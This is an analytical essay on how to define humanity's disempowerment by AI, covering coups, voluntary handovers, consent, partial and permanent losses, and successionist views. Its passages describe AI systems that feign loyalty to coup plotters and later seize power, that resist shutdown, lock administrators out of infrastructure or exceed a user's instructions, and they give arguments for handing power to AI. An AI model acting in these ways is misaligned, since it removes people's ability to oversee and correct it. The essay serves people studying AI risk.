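Power could also become this concentrated without a coup. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council overseeing American AI development, and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems controlled by Apex and another company draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options. The companies' executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to. According to Qureshi, Hadshar similarly expects that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could formally remain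 but no longer restrain an elite. On the nearly-all reading, this would be as much of a loss as a coup, because people would have no say if their votes couldn't change anything.

Great wealth or influence in a few hands does not by itself count as disempowerment, though. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. If a government can still tax Apex, sue it and break it up, the public still has some control over it.

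One reason to keep rule by a few people separate from AI takeover is that preventing one could make the other more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence. A system that is not aligned with human goals might take over, while an aligned one could give the people who control it more power than anyone can be trusted with. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists the erosion of checks on power separately from the loss of control over AI.

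Rule by a few people using AI and takeover by AI itself are also worth studying together. A robot army able to seize a country on a general's behalf could also do so on its own, and 80,000 Hours points out that auditing AI systems' objectives would help guard against both.

A coup could even lead to an AI takeover. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider plotters who use AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seize power themselves. If one plotter had become ruler of the world by then, the number of people with influence would have fallen from billions to one, and would now fall to zero. On the any-human reading, humanity loses its power only when the AI systems depose the ruler, though the other eight billion people might welcome that if the ruler was cruel. On the nearly-all reading, humanity had already lost its power when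 the plotter took over.

### Whether a ruler who depends on AI still rules

One could object that rule by one person through AI is actually AI takeover, because whoever a ruler can't rule without holds the real power. The ruler can't patrol the streets, collect taxes or read every report, so AI systems do all of it. They could stop at any time, and the ruler would then have no more power than an ordinary person.

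This argument proves too much, because it would apply to every past ruler of a large country. Louis XIV, for example, relied on others to collect France's taxes. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have had to rely on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them. This dependence limits a ruler because subordinates have their own aims and may refuse an order. If AI systems really are loyal, a ruler who relies on them is less constrained than any earlier dictator. Forethought warns that a coup's leader could later replace even close allies with AI.

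But some rulers have lost their power to the people who served them. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, until one of them, Pepin the Short, deposed the last king in 751. Duvenaud draws a similar warning from the English monarchy, whose kings once claimed absolute power but became figureheads. He fears that humans who own a vast machine economy could become its "useless head of state". They might not understand the economy, and the systems running it might have no reason to keep serving them.

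Dependence on loyal subordinates has never by itself ended a ruler's power, but this is almost true by definition, since Pepin could no longer be called loyal once he deposed the king. The reply therefore refutes the claim that dependence alone transfers power, but it gives the ruler no way to know whether the AI systems are loyal or waiting for a better moment.

A ruler could also lose effective influence while the systems remained loyal. Someone who approves every proposal without understanding any of them is in the same position as a cabinet that does so, and the same tests apply. If the systems are secretly loyal to the engineer who built them, the engineer is the real ruler, so a human is still in charge.

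To tell human rule from AI takeover, we would need to know what the systems would do if the ruler gave an order they had reason to resist. For example, the ruler might tell them to hold a free election, obey the winner and let the new government switch them off. If they would comply, a human still rules, but if they would refuse, the ruler probably governs only within limits the AI systems have set. A refusal wouldn't be conclusive, because the ruler might have told them years earlier to ignore any such order in case it was given under blackmail.

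## Whether power given up willingly counts

In the willing handover, a population votes to let AI run its government, whereas nobody asks the single ruler's subjects whether they want a ruler. The AI systems don't trick anyone or seize anything. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on whether the word describes who holds power afterwards or how they got it.

### Carlsmith's restriction to unintended losses

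The final premise of Carlsmith's argument concerns only unintentional disempowerment, and Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power. AI systems might turn out to matter morally and have fair claims to political rights, in which case sharing power with them could be right. But Carlsmith thinks humanity should choose this "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why".

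Carlsmith's later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* makes the restriction more precise. An AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown. Humans have lost control if rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. Power that people hand over without being manipulated or coerced doesn't count as a loss of control, even if AI ends up running civilisation. Carlsmith accepts that such a transfer can still be bad. It can also make a later loss of control easier, since an AI system that already runs the police, for example, would need to seize less additional power.

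Carlsmith's restriction to rogue AI excludes more than willing handovers of power. If a doomsday cult builds an AI system to destroy the world and the system obeys, it hasn't gone rogue in his sense. Neither has an AI general that conquers a neighbouring country because a dictator wanted it to. In both cases someone intended the result, but it was imposed on the people who lost power. An intended loss can be imposed on nearly everyone, so it counts as willing only if the people who lose power agree to it.

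Definitions based on the end state don't depend on whether people gave up power willingly. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a handover that permanently ends human influence is disempowerment just as much as a conquest is. Bales's definitions lead to different conclusions about domination and disenfranchisement. People who freely accepted AI rule might not be dominated, just as the basketball coach's players are not, but they could still be disenfranchised, because disenfranchisement doesn't depend on whether they gave their influence away.

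Readers raised a similar case in comments on the forum LessWrong about *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an earlier version of the essay. One imagined AI systems that receive legal rights and gradually acquire most of the wealth, political power and social status by lawful means, while humans continue to thrive. According to the reply, humans would be disempowered if systems not descended from human minds ended up with most of the power, but whether this was bad would depend partly on how valuable the resulting future was.

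Ordinary usage also supports judging by the end state. In 1933, when Newfoundland was close to bankruptcy, its legislature voted to give up self-government, and a commission appointed by Britain governed it from 1934. People would naturally say that Newfoundlanders lost self-government, even though their representatives had asked for the change. Such losses are still losses of power, though Carlsmith can reasonably set them aside in an argument about AI systems that escape human control.

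### Three versions of the handover

Suppose the population votes for AI government for five years at a time. Human officials keep their skills up, and a simple majority can end the arrangement. This is *revocable delegation*, which Sienicki and Sienicki don't count as disempowerment because people can still challenge decisions and change the rules. The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who favours a handover, compares handing power to AI with electing representatives in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The author suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for humans to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention.

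A legal right to take power back from an AI system does little good unless the system would comply and humans could still govern. If an AI general refused to return a dictator's army, Carlsmith would say that it went rogue when it refused. But if the general would have refused at any time in the previous ten years, the dictator was unable to recover the army throughout those years.

Now suppose the vote approves a *binding transfer*, which no later vote can undo. On a definition based on the end state, the population loses its power as soon as the transfer takes effect, however well the AI system governs. In Carlsmith's sense, humans haven't lost control if the vote was free, so the two approaches can give opposite answers even when applied to the same facts.

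A population might also give up power gradually instead of in a single vote. Over thirty years, it lets AI assess taxes, then divide up hospital budgets, schedule police patrols and finally draft laws. It approves each step on good evidence that AI does the job better, but by the end people can no longer run the country or change the arrangement. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a process like this as one in which humans "voluntarily grant" AI more and more power.

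People who agree to each step of giving up power don't thereby agree to the total. Somebody can take out forty loans that each look affordable without ever agreeing to go bankrupt. Chin and colleagues describe how an organisation's official aims can drift away from its values "without any single decision being clearly wrong" if it keeps adopting goals that AI recommends and never checks them against its own priorities.

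This version shows a difference between Carlsmith's two ways of stating the restriction. No AI system has gone rogue, so humans haven't lost control as the later essay defines it. But nobody chose the result deliberately and with full knowledge, so it isn't the kind of power-sharing that the original report allows. Anyone who excludes "voluntary" transfers has to say whether the steps or the outcome must be voluntary.

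Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to involve some distinct decisions, such as giving AI control of the legal system. If so, people would have at least one chance to consider how much power they were giving up in total, although by then they might already depend on the earlier handovers.

### What valid consent would require

If consent can stop a handover of power from being disempowerment, the consent has to be valid. Valid consent has three conditions, each hard to meet: people must know what they are agreeing to, they must have a real alternative, and whoever decides must have the authority to decide for everyone affected.

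People can consent without complete *information*. Patients can consent to surgery without understanding every technique, as long as they know what it is for and what could go wrong. But *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that consent traditionally assumes that people agree to something specific, can foresee its consequences and can reverse it. The paper is about personal data, which AI can use in many ways that people didn't foresee when they agreed to share it. A binding transfer of government to AI would fit these assumptions much less well, since people would be agreeing to whatever a more capable system later decided.

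Bentham's Bulldog would require a good deal of evidence first. AI systems would have to show that they aren't hiding their motives, make good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, and then advise humans on the biggest decisions before taking them over. This would make consent better informed. But how a system behaves while humans can dismiss it is weaker evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

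People may also feel most confident about giving power to AI systems when they have the least reason to be. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions delegate partly because a decision by an AI system looks more objective than one by an official. This appearance of objectivity is most persuasive in fields too complex for humans to check. If the AI system used manipulation to win the vote, the population's approval would not be valid consent.

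The condition of *real alternatives* is hard to meet when states compete. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators, and refusing to adopt better systems may look irresponsible. Suppose the five states in the unwanted arms race each hold a referendum, and all five populations vote to automate. Nobody has deceived the voters, but each population agrees only because it expects the others to automate.

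Pressure doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient with cancer can consent to chemotherapy even though the alternative is death, and a shopkeeper who sells the shop because a new supermarket has opened is still bound by the sale. Each state's vote may therefore be valid as a decision about its own army. But the five votes together don't amount to choosing a world of automated armies, because none of the ballots offered a world without them. The paper suggests that states could create that option if each insisted that its adversaries keep humans in control.

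The third condition is *authority to decide for others*. If 95% of the world's eight billion people voted for a binding transfer of power, 400 million would lose power against their will. Ordinary elections also override minorities, but the losers can campaign again and win the next one. A binding transfer removes that chance, so the usual justification for majority rule doesn't fully apply.

If 95% of people willingly give up power, and anyone who consents does not count as disempowered, then only 5% of humanity has been disempowered and Carlsmith's premise about "~all of humanity" is false. Yet the people who consented have no more say in what happens next than those who did not.

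The decision to give up power might never be put to voters. Qureshi reports the argument that so few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs could strongly influence decisions for the whole civilisation. If a company's staff designed a system to take over government, they would intend the result, but they would have no authority to consent to it for anyone else.

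Children and later generations can't vote either. A hundred years after a binding transfer, almost nobody who voted for it would be alive. If valid consent prevents disempowerment, births and deaths alone would have disempowered the population by then, while the AI system went on governing as before. People born under AI rule would be disempowered even though they never held power, because disempowerment means losing power that one would otherwise have, and they would have had some if their great-grandparents had voted the other way.

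Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand the future to later generations who might not share their values, and few would want to stop this by locking in today's values. The comparison is a good reason to accept successors who think differently, but it doesn't show that people may give away their descendants' power as well as their own.

### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem for individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally respect people's choices about their own lives, but he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery, writing that freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". His reason was that we respect people's choices because we value their liberty, and this choice ends that liberty for good.

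If we respect a population's vote because people should govern themselves, that reason is weaker when they vote for a binding transfer of power to AI, because the transfer ends their self-government. This argument doesn't apply to revocable delegation, since people who can take their power back still govern themselves.

Mill concludes that others shouldn't enforce a slavery contract, which is a moral judgement. But he also assumes that someone who signed the contract and was held to it would be a slave. Signing voluntarily might affect whether anyone had wronged them, but it wouldn't make them free. If the comparison holds, a population that permanently voted away its power has been disempowered, whether or not it had the right to do so.

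But constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them. No living American voted for the original text of the American constitution, and amending it requires the approval of three quarters of the states. Thomas Jefferson found this troubling, and suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones did, and so may owe something in return. Mill, too, accepted that people constantly have to agree to some limits on their freedom.

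This reply shows that binding one's successors doesn't always disempower them. Constitutions restrict some decisions, but they also create the parliaments and courts through which later generations make others. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. It requires future Germans to keep governing themselves, so it is more like a ban on selling oneself into slavery than like the sale. A binding transfer of power to AI would stop later generations from governing themselves. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a constitution that gives an AI court the final say on a few subjects but lets 90% of voters overrule it.

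Bentham's Bulldog raises another objection: leaving power with humans can be irreversible too. Humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so keeping power with the option of handing it to AI later isn't obviously less risky than handing it over with the option of taking it back. This may be right about the risks, but people who wrongly keep power still have it, unlike people who wrongly give it up for good.

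### What successionists say about it

Some people want AI to take over from humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists and describes a symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised for them in New York. Faggella argues that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it now, he argues, but if AI could spread it further and have forms of experience that humans can't imagine, humans should let it. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as something with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and therefore "moral value than all of humanity".

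Faggella doesn't deny that humans would lose power. The notes to the *Peter Singer* episode of Faggella's podcast refer to posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Faggella disagrees with Carlsmith about whether humans ought to keep steering the future.

Bentham's Bulldog writes that the best future "involves us being disempowered in some sense", because humans would no longer make most of the important decisions. The argument is that AI could be wiser, kinder and faster than any human government. It could also look after digital minds, which might vastly outnumber humans and which humans might neglect. If those minds deserve a vote, keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. This argument defends the loss of power as worthwhile, which presupposes that there is a loss.

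Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes closer to rejecting the description. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as part of humanity. If they are our offspring, humanity in a wide sense would keep its power, but calling them that would not give human beings any more influence. Sutton also remarks that most people already have little influence over nation states or nuclear weapons. This suggests that their loss would be small, but it doesn't show that there would be no loss.

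Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, but also that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. Sutton argues that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton recommends embracing this next step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

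People can embrace something they can't prevent. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see, and who stays gladly even though he couldn't leave. If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, humanity is in the same position, and its enthusiasm wouldn't be a choice between real alternatives. Humanity also lacks a unified view, so it's hard to see who could consent on its behalf. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* avoids this difficulty by rejecting the premise that humans will always be unable to coordinate, and therefore the idea that AI dominance is the only option.

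The problem of authority might disappear if people made the choice one at a time. *Alignment and succession* gives the example of someone who comes to know an AI system so compassionate and intelligent that they would rather have it as their descendant than have children. If everyone eventually felt this way, there would be no outvoted minority and no later human generation for the choice to bind. No living person would have to lose power, as in Bostrom's example of a humanity that decides to stop having children.

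## Partial loss and where to draw the line

Most losses of power would be partial. A population that has let AI take over its tax assessments and police patrols may still run its own schools and courts. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on which kinds of partial loss matter and how large the loss has to be.

### Four ways a loss can be partial

Influence can fall in *degree* without disappearing. Britain's House of Lords could once block almost any bill, but since 1949 it has only been able to delay most bills by about a year. If AI systems ran a country and voters could only delay their decisions, the voters would have lost most, but not all, of their influence.

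A loss can also be confined to certain *domains*, such as the economy, culture, the state or the armed forces. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations run by AI agents. Such corporations might come to control much of the economy while humans keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

The *share of people* affected can range from a few individuals to the whole species. Sharma and colleagues studied distorted judgements among individual users of Claude and describe gradual disempowerment as a "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" form of loss.

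Finally, people can lose control at one *level of decision* and keep it at another. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who uses a dog to herd sheep. The shepherd doesn't command each sheep but still has meaningful control of where the flock goes. Similarly, people who let AI plan their meals and journeys might still decide what kind of society they live in. The reserved Earth is the reverse case, where humans settle their daily affairs but not the direction of civilisation.

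A loss in one domain may spread to others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer version of their conference paper, that using one domain to protect another can move the problem. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the state also protected them from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain more control over what they read and watch. Giving voters more power over the state would help with that, but it would also leave the state more exposed to preferences that voters had picked up from AI-made culture.

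### Losses that nobody can rank

Suppose that in one world, humans have 10% of the influence over the economy and 90% of the influence over the armed forces. In another, they have 90% over the economy and 10% over the armed forces. To say in which world humans have lost more, we would have to decide how much each domain matters. If the economy counts for 40% of the total and the armed forces for 60%, humans keep 58% of their influence in the first world and 42% in the second. If the weights are reversed, they keep 42% in the first and 58% in the second.

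The facts about the two worlds don't determine which weights are right. Someone who mostly fears a coup would give the armed forces more weight, and someone who mostly fears poverty would give more to the economy.

Being unable to choose between the two worlds is different from judging their losses equal. If the losses were exactly equal, making one slightly worse would settle the choice. But if AI took over another 1% of the economy in the first world, someone who couldn't choose before would probably still be unable to.

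A world where humans have 10% of the influence in both domains is clearly worse for human power than either of the others. We can confidently rank two losses when one is at least as large in every respect and larger in some, but in many realistic cases each loss will be larger in some respects and smaller in others.

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but they give no universal cut-off. They also say that the scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions people can still contest. Two societies could both score 0.5, one because everyone had lost half their influence and the other because half the population had lost all of theirs. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking disempowerment with measures such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of popular content made by humans, and the complexity of new laws. Each measure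 could be useful, but they have no common unit.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence compared with AI but may live as well as ever, and *absolute disempowerment*, in which humans can no longer secure what they need or keep their basic freedom. They describe both kinds in the economy, culture and the state.

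In the economy, relative disempowerment could look like a boom. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. That share might fall towards zero while people stayed rich through investments or government payments. AI systems would make more and more of the decisions, and eventually nearly all economic activity might serve purposes that no human cares about. Absolute disempowerment would begin when people struggled to meet their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Some things could still be cheap, so a person might have plenty of entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

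Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI produced most of what people read and watched. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it, and it may even harm them. An ideology that ruined its followers used to risk dying out with them, but one that spread among AI systems could survive without any human followers, so less would limit the harm it did.

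Under relative disempowerment, a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less corruption and better services. People would still vote, but neither they nor their politicians would have much effect on what the state did, and the police could prevent any serious protest before it started. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival at its citizens' expense. Its laws would be too complex for anyone to follow without AI, and it would treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk.

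The distinction works better for wealth than for political influence. An economy can grow, so people can have a smaller share of it and still have more. But influence over a single decision doesn't grow. If AI systems gain more say over whether a country goes to war, its citizens have less say, however rich they have become. Citizens who can no longer protest effectively have also lost an ability, even though Kulveit and colleagues list this under relative disempowerment.

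### Ten times richer with one per cent of the total

Suppose humans start with all of the world's resources, 100 units. AI then increases the total a thousandfold, to 100,000 units, and the human share falls to 1%. Humans now have 1,000 units, ten times as much as before, and AI systems have the other 99,000.

| Definition | Does this count as disempowerment? |
|---|---|
| Incapacitation (Bales) | No, if 1,000 units still buy what people need for a good life |
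| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | Largely, if influence over civilisation follows resources |
| Power relative to AI systems (Carlsmith) | Yes |
| Setting and reaching goals (Chin and colleagues) | Not for goals that 1,000 units can secure, but perhaps for goals that AI systems oppose |
| Relative disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes |
| Absolute disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | No, if people can still afford necessities |
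| Permanent loss of meaningful influence (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Only if humans can no longer affect civilisation's long-term course, or regain the ability to |

Several of these answers depend on what the resources can buy. If the amount of land is fixed and everyone spends the same proportion of their wealth on it, humans with 1% of the wealth would end up with 1% of the land. They would be ten times richer on average but have a hundredth of the land they started with. A relative loss of wealth can therefore lead to an absolute loss of anything whose supply doesn't grow with the economy.

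The answers also depend on whether influence follows resources. In the five-seat council, holding a share of the seats did not mean holding an equal share of the power, and the same is true of wealth. If humans could still switch off all the AI systems, they might control the other 99,000 units without owning them.

Finally, they depend on what humans would otherwise have had. Without advanced AI, the economy might only have doubled, giving humans 200 units. They now have five times that, so they could reasonably be pleased. But if they had built advanced AI and kept all the proceeds, they would have had 100,000 units. Compared with that, they have lost 99% and could reasonably complain.

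### The reserved Earth

The reserved Earth comes from an example by Bales, in which AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. They might leave Earth alone out of a minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or because human weapons made taking it too risky.

Humanity would be largely disenfranchised if it had no say beyond Earth, but humans could still create a flourishing civilisation on Earth, so Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this amounts to disempowerment. He argues that what to call the outcome is hard to separate from whether it is bad. The worse it is for humans to have no say beyond Earth, the more reasonable it is to call this disempowerment.

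This is a reasonable description of how people use the word, but it creates a problem for Carlsmith's argument. If we decide whether an outcome counts as disempowerment by how bad it is, then his next premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, becomes partly true by definition.

Bales offers three considerations without settling the matter. The first is whether we are judging the outcome before or after the AI systems exist. In a similar case, where humans and AI systems share one civilisation, Bales suggests it might be just for the AI systems to have more influence if they had moral status and outnumbered humans, but it wouldn't follow that people should want to create such a civilisation. The second is whether the AI systems would build something morally desirable in their part of the galaxy. The third is whether morality is "insatiable", meaning it requires us to devote vast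 resources to doing good if we can.

That last consideration largely determines how much of the future's value lies beyond Earth. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If twice the resources can always do twice as much good, Earth has a negligible share of the future's potential value, and humans have lost control of nearly everything that matters. If what matters is that humanity flourishes somewhere, a well-governed Earth might preserve most of that value. On views in between, further settlements add value, but each adds less than the one before.

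Even if we answered this question, we wouldn't know how much power humans had lost. Suppose 99% of the future's potential value lies beyond Earth, and humans make the most of the 1% on Earth. If the AI systems waste the rest, the future will be 1% as good as it could have been. If they achieve half of the value possible beyond Earth, it will be 50.5% as good. Humans have the same power in both cases, but the AI systems use theirs differently.

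One argument against calling the reserved Earth disempowerment is that humans can't lose stars they have never governed. But if humans would have settled the galaxy without these AI systems, or with AI systems that answered to them, they have lost that future. They have lost much less if they would never have left the solar system.

Separating Earth from everything else is also difficult in practice. Earth's climate and crops depend on sunlight, which crosses 150 million kilometres of space that AI systems would control. If the systems could block some of that light, humans would govern Earth only for as long as the systems let them. Pettit would probably say that the systems dominated humans even if they never blocked any light. The loss is purely partial only if human weapons, or something else, reliably prevent this kind of interference.

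### Whether a shared arrangement would last

Carlsmith doubts that humans could share power for long with AI systems they couldn't dislodge, such as systems that controlled very destructive weapons. Such systems would already have sought power without permission and got away with it. If they had long-term goals, they would still have a reason to want more power, and their continued presence would give them chances to get it.

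In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to specify more precisely when such arrangements could last. In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Let *x* be the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. For calculations, Mohseni sets *x* = 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times more productive AI makes the resources humans hold. If *s* is 1,000, humans need only 0.1% of the total, so the 1% in the example above would be ten times what they need.

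So growth makes humans cheap to keep, but it doesn't give an AI system that doesn't care about them a reason to keep them. Such a system would leave resources to humans only if they had some leverage over it. They might supply something it needs, or be able to damage it if negotiations failed. Let θ stand for how independent the system is of human help, from 0 to 1, and γ for the output it would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of all it could produce. The system would accept a deal that left humans better off than before AI only if

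*x* < 1 − θ + γ

AI systems that ran the rest of the galaxy would presumably need nothing from Earth, so θ would be 1 and the condition would become *x* < γ. Human weapons would have to threaten a larger fraction of the systems' output than the share of resources humans need. As the systems spread to more stars, weapons based on Earth would threaten a smaller fraction of that output. But Earth would also become smaller relative to everything the systems owned, so they would gain less by taking it. Whether the deterrent lasted would depend on whether the threat or the gain shrank faster.

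Mohseni accepts that AI systems might leave humans alone if they could get what they wanted without taking anything humans had. This is less likely if their goals are insatiable, since they would then also have some use for Earth's land and energy. A system that cared enough about humans could also let them keep their share even if no threat forced it to.

A party that is becoming stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it no longer has to. Mohseni therefore thinks that any way of binding AI systems to a deal is most likely to work if humans set it up while they still have leverage. Even then, the systems might later outwit whoever or whatever enforces the deal.

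Humans who care only about what they consume might be happy with their 1%. But people may also value being able to correct AI systems. If they do, Mohseni's model implies that they will be better off than before only if the systems care enough about them to accept correction.

People who share power still have some, even if the arrangement may not be stable. If humans have half the influence today and will probably have none in 50 years, they are at serious risk of disempowerment, but that risk does not reduce the influence they have now.

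### Near-total loss, meaningful influence and graded schemes

Carlsmith's premise about "~all of humanity" sets one of the highest thresholds in use. It clearly includes a world where AI systems hold the survivors captive. It excludes power-sharing, and perhaps also a world where humans keep a twentieth of their former influence, however bad life there might be. People are likely to agree about the cases that meet such a high threshold. But it works poorly for the ten-times-richer humans, whose 1,000 units are close to nothing as a share of the total (1%) but far more than humans have ever had.

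Other writers ask whether humans keep *meaningful* influence. For Sienicki and Sienicki, this means that people can in practice shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, through suitable institutions. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every machine. Under this threshold, people who can still vote but whose votes change nothing are disempowered, while ordinary delegation and temporary interruptions of control don't count as disempowerment. The threshold leaves borderline cases to judgement. If citizens could reverse one AI decision in twenty, for example, people could disagree about whether that influence is meaningful.

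Kulveit and colleagues use a similar threshold, describing disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The natural reading of "or" here is that such humans can do neither. On that reading, the humans with 1,000 units wouldn't qualify, because they can command plenty of resources, although they are a clear example of what the same paper calls relative disempowerment. They might qualify if lacking just one of these abilities were enough.

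A graded scheme avoids having to choose a single line. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort events in which people lose control of AI by *severity*, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They compare stopping it to halting a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again. The scheme has three categories:

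- *Deviation* covers minor harm that is easy to contain, such as an AI agent buying something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great harm that people can eventually contain, possibly at a high cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals slow to a crawl before people manage to take it offline.
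- *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to draw the boundaries and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a threshold the American government has used for national-level events. They valued extinction at about $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

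The damage at the upper end of the bounded category is therefore nearly 400,000 times as great as at its lower end. Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. The $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise would score 81 on this scale, even though it is less than 0.2% of the figure for extinction.

Stix and colleagues also used the same economic estimate for both axes, because they had no separate way to measure persistence. Every scenario therefore gets the same score for persistence as for severity, and readers can't use the graph to tell a brief disaster from a lasting but milder one. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect measure and invite others to find better ones. How long a loss lasts, and whether anyone could undo it, is a separate question from how large it is.

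The scheme is harder still to apply to disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues leave out of their report as too uncertain. They describe an existential catastrophe as humanity losing control over its future in an absolute sense, which seems to include a peaceful and permanent loss of all influence. But such a loss might cost nothing in dollars. The humans with 1,000 units have lost 99% of the total but gained 900 units, which would count as a benefit on an economic measure.

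Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries are exact and expect others to divide the middle category further. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can tell when control was lost, especially in advance. A graded scheme lets people describe such a loss as it grows, but someone still has to decide which grade should make a government act.

### Whether vagueness is harmless

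In the sorites paradox, taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to turn it into something else, so by repeating the step we could conclude that a single grain is still a heap. The same reasoning applies to disempowerment. A government that makes 10,000 decisions a year doesn't lose its power by handing one of them to AI. If handing over one more never makes the difference either, the government could hand over all 10,000 and still have its power, which is absurd.

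The sorites paradox shows that "disempowerment" is vague, but vague words can still have clear uses. We can recognise bald men even though nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Similarly, an argument about captives who have lost all their influence doesn't need a precise threshold for disempowerment.

Vagueness matters more when someone has to act on a borderline case. A treaty that required states to intervene before their citizens were "disempowered" would invite arguments about when they had to act. Vagueness also makes forecasts harder to compare, because two forecasters could have different thresholds in mind. The usual solution is to choose a line and accept that it is somewhat arbitrary. For example, countries need a voting age, even though people don't suddenly become wiser when they turn 18.

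The danger is greatest when people follow the paradox's reasoning and hand over each decision because they think one more can't make a difference. Sometimes it does, as when the third AI member of the five-seat council took away the humans' majority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. It also repeats a call from Kulveit and colleagues for research into the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Such points, if found, would be natural places to draw the line, even if the word "disempowerment" remained vague.

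But some borderline cases come from disagreement about what to measure, rather than from vagueness. On the reserved Earth, humans fully control one planet and nothing beyond it, and both sides of the dispute can know this precisely. Setting the threshold at 50%, or at 5%, wouldn't help them unless they first agreed on what it was a percentage of.

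## What makes a loss permanent

Carlsmith's premise requires a permanent loss of power, but writers use "permanent" or "irreversible" to make at least four different claims about a loss:

- *Endless*: humans never get their power back.
- *Inescapable*: nothing humans could do would get it back.
- *Unlikely to end*: humans will very probably not get it back.
- *Too costly to end*: humans could get it back, but only at a price they couldn't accept.

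Strictly speaking, a permanent loss is one that never ends. A loss that does end can still be inescapable for a long time. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland between them in 1795. Polish risings in 1830 and 1863 failed, and it is hard to see what the Poles could have done by themselves to get their state back. They regained it in 1918, after the First World War had brought down all three monarchies. Other losses never end even though the victims could have reversed them. A family that never sues over stolen land loses it for good, even if any court would have returned it.

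### The hundred-year regency

Suppose the hundred-year regency begins in 2050, when AI systems take over the government of the world. In 2150 they return control to humans, who could not have forced them out sooner.

| Claim about the loss | Is it true of the regency? |
|---|---|
| Endless | No |
| Inescapable | Yes, until 2150 |
| Unlikely to end | Depends on what people know about the AI systems |
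| Too costly to end | Not if people wait, and no price would end it sooner |

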